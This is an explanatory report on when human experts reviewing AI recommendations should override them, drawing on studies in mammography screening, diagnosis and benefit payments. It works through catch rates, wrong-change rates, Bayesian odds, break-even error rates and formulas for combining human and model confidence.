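# When experts should override AI recommendations

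## What a reviewer can do with an AI recommendation

AI systems now recommend decisions in medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, and in many of these settings a human expert makes the final decision. The expert can correct the AI's mistakes, which is the usual argument for this arrangement, but can also introduce new ones, so the arrangement improves decisions only under certain conditions. In this report, a *reviewer* is a human expert who sees an AI recommendation and has authority over the final decision, and an *override* is a reviewer's final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

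In Germany's breast-cancer screening program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 screening sites that used an AI system between July 2021 and February 2023. A radiologist using the system reads the images first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in images that the system rates as highly suspicious, the system shows an alert marking the suspect region, and the radiologist must look again and accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women screened with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They rejected 1,156 and accepted 1,077, and the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls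 and 204 cancer diagnoses.

A radiologist who accepts the alert adopts the AI's assessment, and one who rejects it uses their own instead. Many recommendations also allow *modification*, an override that changes part or degree of the AI's output without replacing it. For example, a clinician can modify a treatment plan for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes clinicians choosing from a grid, with the volume of fluid on one axis and the dose of blood-pressure drugs on the other. Clinicians who got poor advice often chose a plan one square away from one the AI had mentioned. This helped preserve the quality of their decisions, even though they showed little ability to tell poor advice from good. It is hard to say how much of this was modification, because about a third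 of plans lay next to one of the AI's, and the share was nearly the same among clinicians who had no AI.

### The four outcomes of review

The 204 cancers show that accepting alerts did some good, but they don't show whether the 1,156 overrides spared healthy women a recall or missed tumours. Eisemann and colleagues expect to find that out only from two to three years of follow-up.

To judge overrides one needs the right answer for every case, including the cases where the reviewer went against the AI. The recommendation is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, which makes four possible outcomes, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their whole analysis of review on them. An experiment can fill in all four. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge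 whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts settled the right answers beforehand, and the researchers picked the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none dealt in them for a living, so their results illustrate the arithmetic of review better than they illustrate expertise. Scaled to 1,000 decisions, the results were these:

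| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (750 cases) | 542 right decisions | 208 wrong decisions |
| AI wrong (250 cases) | 153 wrong decisions | 97 right decisions |

Two rates summarise the table. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, here 97 out of 250 (39%). The *wrong-change rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, here 208 out of 750 (28%). Although the catch rate was higher, review did harm because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. The participants ended with 639 right decisions, whereas the model alone would have had 750. At the same two rates, review would have done less harm with a less accurate model, and would have helped if the model had been wrong often enough. The *break-even error rate* is the AI error rate below which review does more harm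 than good.

In a task with only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. Diagnosis has many possible answers, so a doctor may replace the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, which is an override but not a catch. An override of a sound recommendation doesn't always introduce an error either. For example, a manager who changes a sound price by a few cents has overridden it without making it wrong.

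### Why the override rate is a poor guide

Organisations that deploy AI can easily count overrides without knowing the right answers, but the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides improved decisions. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode 30.5% of the advice, or 305 recommendations per 1,000, while the model made 250 errors per 1,000. With that override rate, 94.5% of final decisions would have been right if the overrides had included all 250 errors, and 44.5% if every override had fallen on a correct answer. Schoeffer and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a reviewer overrides three. The reviewer may end with ten, eight, six or four right decisions, depending on how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

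By their analysis, a reviewer who overrode 305 of the 1,000 car valuations at random would get about 60% of the 1,000 right on average. The participants got 64% right, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to justify overriding it so often.

A low override rate is no easier to interpret. Doctors who override one recommendation in a hundred may have an excellent system, or may have stopped checking it. A change in the rate can also mislead. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, the override rate fell from 35% to 26% and the share of right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Decisions improved because participants agreed more often with a model that was usually right. Their catch rate did not improve; it went from 44% to 35%, a fall that chance could account for.

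In a task with two possible answers, a reviewer who overrides more than twice as many cases as the AI gets wrong must do worse than the AI alone. If the AI errs on 100 cases in 1,000 and the reviewer overrides 250, at most 100 of those overrides can be corrections. At least 150 are therefore new errors, which is more than the 100 the AI made.

### Better than whom?

So far the comparison has been with the AI working alone. A full assessment needs three scores on the same task: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. *Augmentation* means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. *Complementarity* asks for more, namely that the human with AI does better than either the human alone or the AI alone. (The literature is not uniform here. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word for any improvement on the AI alone, which comes to the same thing whenever the AI is the stronger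 of the two.)

A human-AI team can easily achieve augmentation, which means outperforming the human alone, without achieving complementarity, which means outperforming the AI alone as well. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on written descriptions of difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Most studies of such teams have also found augmentation without complementarity.

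A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the tool should compare their performance with and without it, and on this evidence the tool helps. Whether doctors should then overrule the tool depends on how well the AI scores alone. The trial's results on this are discouraging for the doctors, but its written vignettes are tidied cases built around a single diagnosis, unlike those of real patients.

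The human-alone score also depends on which doctors it comes from. The doctors in the AI group answered once before they saw any suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Using the first answers as the baseline would put the AI's benefit at 32 percentage points. The separate control group is a safer baseline because doctors who know they will get help may put less work into a first attempt, although the trial did not test this.

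People and AI can achieve complementarity, meaning that they make fewer errors together than either would alone, because they tend to err on different cases. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 imaginary cases in which the AI is wrong on 13 and the human on 15, but both are wrong on only 5. A team that always picked the better of the two answers would make 5 errors. The paper's hypothetical team makes 9, fewer than either member makes alone. With 14, it would have done better than the human but worse than the AI. A team could in principle make fewer than 5 errors, because discussion sometimes produces an answer that neither member started with. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no cancer might together conclude that the tumour is benign.

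A team that makes 9 errors in 25 cases is still wrong 36% of the time. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects that an unskilled human and an inaccurate AI can achieve complementarity just by performing less badly together than either does alone. Teams therefore also need to meet a *required standard*, which is the highest error rate, or lowest quality, at which a decision may be used. The German screening study set such a standard in advance. AI-supported reading would pass if its cancer detection rate was at most 10% lower than that of ordinary reading, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The rate turned out to be 17.6% higher. That standard is relative to existing practice, but others are absolute, and a team can outperform both of its members and still fail to meet an absolute standard.

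### What the reviewer knows, and how the reviewer errs

A reviewer can sometimes beat a more accurate AI by using *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the AI was not given. A radiologist may have spoken to the patient, for example, while the AI has only the scan. Hemmer and colleagues created private information in one experiment by having the AI estimate house prices from a table of data, while participants also saw a photograph of the house. *Information overlap* is the share of the AI's information that the reviewer already has. It was nearly complete in the used-car experiment, where the model and the participants were both given the photographs, specifications and asking price. The participants could improve on the model only by interpreting the same evidence better, which they did not do.

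Two well-known tendencies cause reviewers to make mistakes. *Automation bias* is accepting a wrong recommendation because it came from a machine. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Both terms describe why a reviewer made a decision, while the four-outcome table records only the result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is not always automation bias, since the reviewer may have reached the same wrong answer unaided.

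A wrong acceptance is not always a bad decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reviewers by how a case turned out from judging them by whether they relied on whoever was expected to do better. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of cases of a certain kind, the reviewer is right on 80%, and nothing indicates which cases the AI gets wrong. The reviewer's best policy is then to accept every recommendation, even though five in every hundred will be wrong. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence against a reviewer. The catch rate and wrong-change rate over several hundred cases are much better evidence.

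### Judging first or seeing the AI's answer first

A reviewer can see an AI recommendation either after forming a judgement or from the start. The German screening system used both approaches. It showed alerts after the radiologist's own reading, but it also tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. Eisemann and colleagues think that holding back the alert limits automation bias, while the tag may use the same bias to reduce needless recalls. Radiologists still sent 8,032 tagged examinations to a conference, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer. For the remaining examinations, about 39%, the system showed neither tag nor alert and left the decision to the radiologists. A rule for passing a case to a human instead of deciding it is called *deferral*, although radiologists in this study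 also read all the other examinations.

Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's recommendation helps anyone studying overrides, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought unaided. But the record is informative only where the reviewer and the AI differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the reviewer relied on the AI.

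The drawback of judging first is that people may cling to their first answer. In the kidney trial, where doctors judged first, GPT-5 was right on 178 answers that the doctors initially got wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of them. The other 93 count as overrides of a correct recommendation, even though the doctors only kept their original answers. They were much better at keeping correct first answers, changing only one of 69 after a wrong suggestion. The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much of this stubbornness came from judging first.

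*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, a model well behind current ones. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those who judged first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors who had only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who judged first. However, the researchers noticed that the AI's opinion may not have been independent when doctors judged first. Those doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that GPT-4 drew on them despite an instruction to analyse the case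 independently.

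## Whose answer to take when the expert and the AI disagree

Reviewers will sometimes reach a different answer from the AI and have to choose between the two. The choice depends on which of them is more likely to be right about that case, and that isn't always the one with the better overall record.

### The rule for one yes-or-no case

Suppose the question is whether a scan shows a tumour. The AI's answer is yes and the reviewer's is no. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this pair of answers into odds. Let *a* be the probability that the AI gives the right answer and *h* the probability that the reviewer does, and assume for now that neither figure depends on whether there is a tumour. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. If there is a tumour, the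 chance of getting this pair of answers is *a* × (1 − *h*), because the AI must be right and the reviewer wrong. If there is no tumour, the chance of the same pair is (1 − *a*) × *h*. Therefore

odds that the AI is right = prior odds × [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*]

The prior odds are the odds of a tumour before the reviewer or the AI looked at the scan. If these are even, the first term is 1 and the result favours the reviewer only when *h* is larger than *a*. The reviewer should then override only if they are more likely than the AI to be right on this case.

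If an AI is 90% accurate and a reviewer is 80% accurate, then out of 1,000 cases, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260 (26%). The AI is right in 180 of those disagreements (69%) and the reviewer in 80, so a reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would correct 80 errors and introduce 180. When the two agree, their shared answer is right 97% of the time, more often than either is alone.

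Prior odds are seldom even, and they can reverse the result. Suppose that one patient in ten has the disease, the AI's answer is positive and the reviewer's is negative. The odds of disease are 1/9 × 9 × 1/4, or one to four, so the reviewer, though less accurate, has an 80% chance of being right. Even a good test gives many false positives when a disease is uncommon. Among 1,000 patients, the AI would flag 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. However, many systems report a probability that already accounts for how common the disease is, and a reviewer should not lower it again for rarity, because that would count the same fact twice.

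### Overriding only where the reviewer is strong

On these figures, and with even prior odds, the 80% reviewer should never override the 90% AI. But an average of 80% can cover wide variation. Suppose the reviewer is 99% accurate on 30% of cases, can recognise those cases, and is about 72% accurate on the rest, which still averages 80%. If the reviewer overrides only on the strong cases, then out of 1,000 cases, 297 of the 300 strong ones are decided correctly, and the AI gets 630 of the other 700 right. The total is 927, or 92.7%, which is better than either alone. This would take only about 32 overrides, about 30 of which would correct an AI error.

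The gain shrinks as the AI improves, as the right decisions per 1,000 cases show:

| AI accuracy | AI alone | Reviewer overrides only on strong cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 927 | 27 |
| 95% | 950 | 962 | 12 |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 0 |

At 99% the AI is as accurate as the reviewer is on their best cases, and there is nothing left to gain.

### When both make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the AI does equally well on the reviewer's strong cases and on the others. This is generous to the reviewer, since a case that is easy for a specialist may well be easy for the AI too. Suppose the AI is still 90% accurate overall, but 99% accurate on the reviewer's strong cases and 86% accurate elsewhere. The reviewer's overrides then don't raise the total. If instead the AI is 80% accurate on the reviewer's strong cases and 94% accurate elsewhere, the same overrides raise the total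 to 95.7%. An organisation that knows only the AI's overall accuracy can't tell these situations apart.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the extreme case, the reviewer also gets all 100 of the AI's wrong cases wrong. The two then disagree on only 100 cases, and the AI is right in all of them. They agree on the other 900, but 100 of those shared answers are wrong. Shared answers are therefore right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's answers overall, so agreement is no reason for more confidence.

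### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far we have counted a missed tumour and a needless recall as equally bad. If they are not, the reviewer should choose the answer with the lower expected harm, which may not be the more probable one. Let *F* be the harm from a false positive and *M* the harm from a false negative. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed tumour is nine times as harmful as a needless recall, this threshold is 10%.

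In the earlier example of a 90% AI and an 80% reviewer with even prior odds, the probability of disease is 31% if the AI's answer is negative and the reviewer's is positive. The reviewer is probably wrong, but overriding the AI is still the better decision if a miss is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. This threshold is the AI's odds of being right divided by the reviewer's, or 9 ÷ 4. For a 99% AI, the threshold is 99 ÷ 4, or about 25.

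If the AI's answer is positive but the reviewer thinks the patient is healthy, the reviewer should override it only if a false alarm is more than 2.25 times as bad as a miss, which is rarely true in cancer screening. Reviewers there should therefore override the AI freely to order further tests but sparingly to rule them out. The German screening program partly reflects this approach, since either radiologist can send a case to a conference.

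The developer may already have accounted for the harm from different errors when setting the AI's threshold. If an AI flags every scan with a tumour probability above 10%, the developer expects most of the scans flagged near that threshold to show no tumour. A reviewer who overrides those flags because cancer is unlikely undoes the developer's choice. To apply the rule properly, the reviewer needs to see the AI's probability as well as its recommendation.

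### When there are more than two answers

Overriding an AI's diagnosis can replace one wrong answer with another, so evidence against the AI's answer is not always evidence for the doctor's. Suppose an AI diagnoses 60% of difficult cases correctly and a doctor 40%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong diagnosis. They disagree in 76% of cases. The AI is right in 47% of those disagreements, the doctor in 21%, and neither in 32%.

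A doctor who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis should compare the probability that it is right with the probability that their own is right. Even if the AI's diagnosis is probably wrong, the doctor's may be even less likely to be right, and replacing the AI's diagnosis would then make matters worse. If both probabilities are low, ordering another test or asking a colleague may be better than accepting either diagnosis.

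### The broken leg

A reviewer could be 99% sure of a case on which the AI is usually right by knowing a decisive fact that the AI doesn't take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula, because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to include but settles the matter when it occurs.

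Bayes' theorem shows how strong such a fact has to be. The formula gives odds of nine to one that the professor will go out. To justify an override, the new fact must be more than nine times as likely on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A fresh leg cast easily passes this test. If instead a colleague thought he looked tired, and he looks tired twice as often before an evening at home, the odds fall only to 4.5 to one, and the formula's prediction still has an 82% chance of being right. If the formula gave a 99% chance that he would go out, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

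The fact must also be private information, meaning that the expert has it and the AI doesn't. A doctor who overrides the AI because the patient is 85 doesn't have a broken-leg case if the AI already had the patient's age.

Real broken legs, meaning decisive facts that make the formula wrong, are rare, and a few imagined ones can cancel the benefit of catching them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases contain such a fact and the reviewer spots all ten. The reviewer also sees an exception in 50 ordinary cases, on which the formula is 90% accurate. In a yes-or-no task, overriding the formula in all 60 cases corrects 15 errors and introduces 45. The reviewer could override only about 12 ordinary cases before the new errors outnumbered the corrections.

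Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians overrule formulas too often. In the few studies where clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could overrule it, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula, because their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Dawes and colleagues allowed that clinicians who overruled it more sparingly might beat the formula, but nobody had tested this adequately.

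Their evidence concerns simple statistical formulas with fixed inputs, which could not take account of an extra fact such as a broken leg. A reviewer who works with a language model can often type in the missing fact and ask again. The choice is then between the reviewer's answer and the revised recommendation, and the case for overriding is weaker if the model has taken the fact into account.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

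The reviewer in the worked example gained 27 decisions per 1,000 only because they could recognise their strong cases. Li and Steyvers analyse this ability in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is the degree to which a person or system is more confident when right than when wrong. Li and Steyvers distinguish it from *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

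A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and have no metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that their confidence is no guide to which of their answers are right. For example, two calibrated reviewers might both be 80% accurate, but one reports 80% confidence on every case, while the other reports 99% on the strong cases and 72% on the rest. Only the second ever has grounds to override an AI answer that is 90% likely to be right. One measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first reviewer scores 0.5 and the second about 0.68, so even moderate sensitivity can be useful.

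Poor calibration is easier to repair. Suppose a reviewer reports 100% confidence on the strong cases and 95% on the others. If they acted on those figures, they would override the AI at every disagreement and do harm. But an organisation with records of past cases could learn that this reviewer is right only 72% of the time when they report 95% confidence, and correct for it. This correction can't help a reviewer who is equally confident about every case.

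The AI's confidence, like the reviewer's, can help decide whose answer to take. Under Li and Steyvers's rule, each level of reviewer accuracy has a switch-point, which is the level of AI confidence at which the AI is as likely to be right as the reviewer. The reviewer's answer is better when the AI's confidence is below that point, and the AI's is better when it is above. A reviewer who can't tell their own good answers from their bad ones can therefore still help by taking over when the AI is unsure.

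The more accurate AI does not always help an expert more. Li and Steyvers's formula gives the accuracy that a reviewer can reach by making the best use of an AI's confidence. For a reviewer who is 80% accurate and has no idea which answers are right, the result is 91.3% with an AI that is 90% accurate and scores 0.76 on the measure of sensitivity. It is 92.5% with an AI that is only 85% accurate but scores 0.92.

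To test the theory, Li and Steyvers used photographs of everyday objects that other researchers had distorted with visual noise. People had labelled each picture and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and 20 versions of five image classifiers had labelled the same pictures. Li and Steyvers paired every person with every classifier, giving 4,000 pairs, and had a computer take the answer with the higher expected accuracy. Among pairs with similar human and AI accuracy, a pair did better when the person or the AI had greater sensitivity. The effect of the AI's sensitivity was about half as large as the theory predicted.

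Even that result may overstate how well the method works, because Li and Steyvers estimated how reliable each confidence level was on the same pictures they used to score the result. No person in this test saw an AI's answer. They leave it to future experiments to test whether people can use an AI's metacognitive sensitivity when they make their own decisions.

### Letting a formula combine the answers

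A reviewer who applies these rules in their head has to weigh two probabilities, a base rate, and perhaps the relative harm of each kind of error. An organisation can instead collect the expert's and the AI's answers and combine them with a formula. The expert then supplies evidence but no longer has the final say, so this is an alternative to overriding.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed such a formula for cases where the person gives only an answer and the model gives a probability for every option. It requires a record of how often people give each answer when each option is true. It also adjusts the model's probabilities, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. For each option, the formula multiplies the model's adjusted probability by the rate at which people give this person's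 answer when that option is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' theorem again, with the same assumption that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

In one example, a person looked at a distorted photograph of a bear and answered "dog". The classifier gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which the adjustment lowered to 0.78. After taking the human answer into account, the formula still favoured "bear", at 0.74, but it would have chosen "dog" if the classifier had been less confident.

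The formula can also arrive at an answer that neither party preferred. Say a model gives "bear" 0.50, "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.05, and the person answers "dog". If people answer "dog" for 90% of dogs, 20% of cats and 1% of bears, the formula picks "cat", with a probability of 64%. (These numbers are invented.)

Kerrigan and colleagues tried the method on two sets of images that online workers had labelled. On the first, the error rate was 4.62% for humans, 6.10% for the model and 2.85% for the combination. On the second, a set of distorted photographs, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. Ten images with known answers were enough to set up a combination that beat both the humans and the model, because the method starts from a reasonable guess about human accuracy and fits only one number to correct the model's confidence.

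These results depended on the model's confidence. Kerrigan and colleagues changed a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. The combination did little better than the model alone when the model was very overconfident, and little better than the human alone when it was very underconfident. A fixed rule such as "always follow the AI" or "always follow the expert" always gives one party's vote more weight. That party wins every disagreement, so the result can never beat the better of the two.

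These were ordinary people naming everyday objects, with image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied experts and language models. They used data from 171 neuroscientists, who had each seen three pairs of abstracts from a pool of 100. One abstract in each pair was genuine, and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. The neuroscientists picked the one they thought was genuine and rated their confidence on a slider, which gave 503 usable judgments. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, did the same task. Each version chose the abstract whose wording was more predictable to the model, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

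The formula is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each party's confidence counts as positive if it chose the first abstract and negative if it chose the second. The regression multiplies each of these values by a weight learned from other cases, adds the results and converts the sum into the probability that the first abstract is the right choice. A party whose confidence better predicts whether it is right gets a larger weight.

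The language models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. Adding a human to a model also helped more than adding another model. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the same pairs being difficult for the models, while the neuroscientists had trouble with different pairs from the models. Kerrigan and colleagues had found something similar with image classifiers, where combining two models often did not improve on the better one.

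When Yáñez and colleagues kept each party's choice but discarded its confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped. But on the distorted photographs that Li and Steyvers also used, discarding confidence made no difference to human-machine teams, apparently because the classifiers gave high probabilities to almost everything.

In the preprint of the study, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that the neuroscientists were right in 63.2% of low-confidence judgments, 66.5% of moderate-confidence ones and 81.9% of high-confidence ones. These figures give a score of about 0.59 on the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means no separation. High-confidence judgments made up 29% of the total, almost the same share as in the worked example, but only 82% of them were correct, compared with 99% for the imaginary reviewer. If the AI had been 90%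 accurate on every kind of case, even the confident experts should never have overridden it. They could help only on cases where the AI was less accurate than that and its own confidence showed it.

Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose weak models and the test items where the gap between humans and models was smallest, because they expected that a human could add little to a far superior model. Their results are good evidence that experts can help a model of roughly their own ability, but they don't show that experts could help the much stronger models of 2026. An earlier analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, which Li and Steyvers cite, found that a human and a model can do better together than either alone only if the gap in their accuracy stays within certain limits.

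## How the AI's error rate and the required standard decide whether review helps

The rules so far apply when a reviewer already has two conflicting answers. Before that, an organisation must decide whether experts should review the AI's output at all. It makes this decision for thousands of cases at once, without knowing which ones the AI will get wrong.

### The error rate after review

Let *q* be the AI's error rate, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* their wrong-change rate. A final decision can be wrong because the AI made an error that the reviewer didn't correct, which happens in a share *q*(1 − *d*) of cases. It can also be wrong because the reviewer spoiled a correct output, which happens in a share (1 − *q*)*w*. Therefore

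error rate after review = *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*w*

Review helps only if the errors it removes, *qd*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *q*)*w*. Rearranging gives

*q* > *w* ÷ (*d* + *w*)

Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above a break-even rate. To calculate that rate, divide the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils by the sum of that share and the share of errors the reviewer corrects. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, it is 0.03 ÷ (0.60 + 0.03), or 4.8%. If the AI is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases, this reviewer corrects 120 of them and spoils 24 of the other 800, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. If the AI is wrong on only 20 cases, the reviewer corrects 12 and spoils about 29 of the other 980, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.7%.

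The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *w* to *d*. A cautious reviewer who catches 20% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs also breaks even at 4.8%, but does less good above that rate and less harm below it. Participants in the used-car experiment caught 39% of the model's errors and spoiled 28% of its correct answers, so their break-even rate was 42%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error rate of 50%, not much higher, so almost any usable model would have done better without them.

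The formula gives all errors equal weight. If the errors a reviewer catches are on average five times as harmful as the ones they introduce, each catch counts five times as much, and the break-even rate in the example drops from 4.8% to about 1%.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove the limit. If a second reviewer has the same two rates, the 10.4% error rate falls to 6.8%. A third reviewer brings it to 5.5%, and further rounds approach 4.8%. If the AI's error rate starts at 2%, repeated review raises it towards 4.8%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for language models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Like *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), it separates the chance that a right answer stays right from the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Human reviewers in sequence would probably do worse than the formula predicts,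 because the early ones remove the easy errors.

An organisation can measure the catch rate only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a good AI is rarely wrong. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 decisions contain about 20 errors. If the reviewer catches 12 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, and the break-even rate between 3.7% and 7.1%. The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves, because reviewers who rarely see errors tend to check less carefully.

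### Adding a required standard

Review may reduce errors and still leave too many. If at most a share *S* of decisions may be wrong, and *d* and *w* add up to less than 1, a reviewed AI meets the standard only when

*q* ≤ (*S* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *d* − *w*)

With a 5% standard, a reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers can meet the standard if the AI's error rate is no higher than 5.4%. An AI at 5% or below meets the standard without review, so this reviewer is needed only for AIs with error rates between 5% and 5.4%. A stronger reviewer, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct answers, can meet the standard with an AI error rate of up to 21%. Raising the weaker reviewer's catch rate to 80% would raise the limit from 5.4% to 11.8%, and cutting their wrong-change rate to 1% instead would raise it to 10.3%.

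If the standard allows an error rate of at most 2%, the weaker reviewer can't meet it with any AI, because this reviewer would introduce errors into 3% of even a perfect AI's outputs. An AI with a 1.5% error rate would meet the standard alone, but review would raise the error rate to 3.6%.

US states will soon face an explicit standard of this kind in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a percentage of all benefits, is 6% or more. One way to lower the rate is to have experienced staff check each caseworker's decision before benefits are paid. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated such checks using past audit records. In the simulation, a caseworker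 decides first, an AI tool flags possible mistakes in the file, and a reviewer checks the flags.

The tool flags 80% of the mistakes that are visible in the file, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real mistakes it flags, so together they correct 64% of visible mistakes. They correct none of the mistakes that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has yet shown how well generative AI finds SNAP errors. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags.

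Chohlas-Wood's simulated reviewers correct some mistakes and miss others, but never spoil a correct payment. With *w* at zero, the break-even error rate is also zero, so only staff time limits how much review is worthwhile. This assumption also lowers the catch rate a state needs to meet the standard. If all payments were the same size, a state with a 10% error rate would need to catch just over 40% of errors to get below 6%. If its reviewers also spoiled 2% of correct payments, they would need to catch more than 58%.

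The law gives most organisations no accuracy figure, so they must choose their own. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, treats this choice as partly a value judgement. An organisation that wants its AI to match human performance must still decide whether to match the average expert or the best one. An AI slightly worse than a human may be acceptable in some uses, while in others it may have to be much better. The organisation must also decide whether the standard applies to each group of people separately, because an overall error rate of 5% can consist of 4% for nine-tenths of patients and 14% for the rest.

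### Accept, review, hand over or use neither

The choice also depends on how well the expert does without the AI. Ignoring ties, the AI's error rate, the expert's error rate and the standard can be ranked in six orders. The table gives an example of each with a 5% standard, and shows the error rate after review by the weaker reviewer (60% and 3%) and the stronger one (80% and 1%).

| AI alone | Expert alone | AI with weaker reviewer | AI with stronger reviewer | What to do |
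|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.7% | 1.4% | Accept the AI's output, or review it with the stronger reviewer |
| 2% | 10% | 3.7% | 1.4% | The same, but never hand over to the expert, who fails the standard |
| 4% | 2% | 4.5% | 1.8% | Accept if time matters most; for fewer errors, hand over or use the stronger reviewer |
| 10% | 4% | 6.7% | 2.9% | Hand over, or review with the stronger reviewer |
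| 10% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.9% | Review with the stronger reviewer; otherwise use neither |
| 20% | 10% | 10.4% | 4.8% | Review with the stronger reviewer; otherwise use neither |

When the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and the expert on 4%, review by the weaker reviewer leaves an error rate of 6.7%, which fails the standard, although the expert working alone would meet it. The weaker reviewer and the expert can be the same person, because someone reviewing the AI's work may accept errors they would not have made themselves. An organisation that adds an AI and keeps the expert as a safeguard may therefore end up with a worse process than before.

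Review is most useful in the last two rows, where neither the AI nor the expert meets the required standard alone but the two together do. An organisation has to measure *d* and *w* on reviewed cases to find out whether it is in this position. It can't infer them from the expert's own error rate, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. A person who gets 15% of cases wrong unaided might still catch 80% of an AI's errors.

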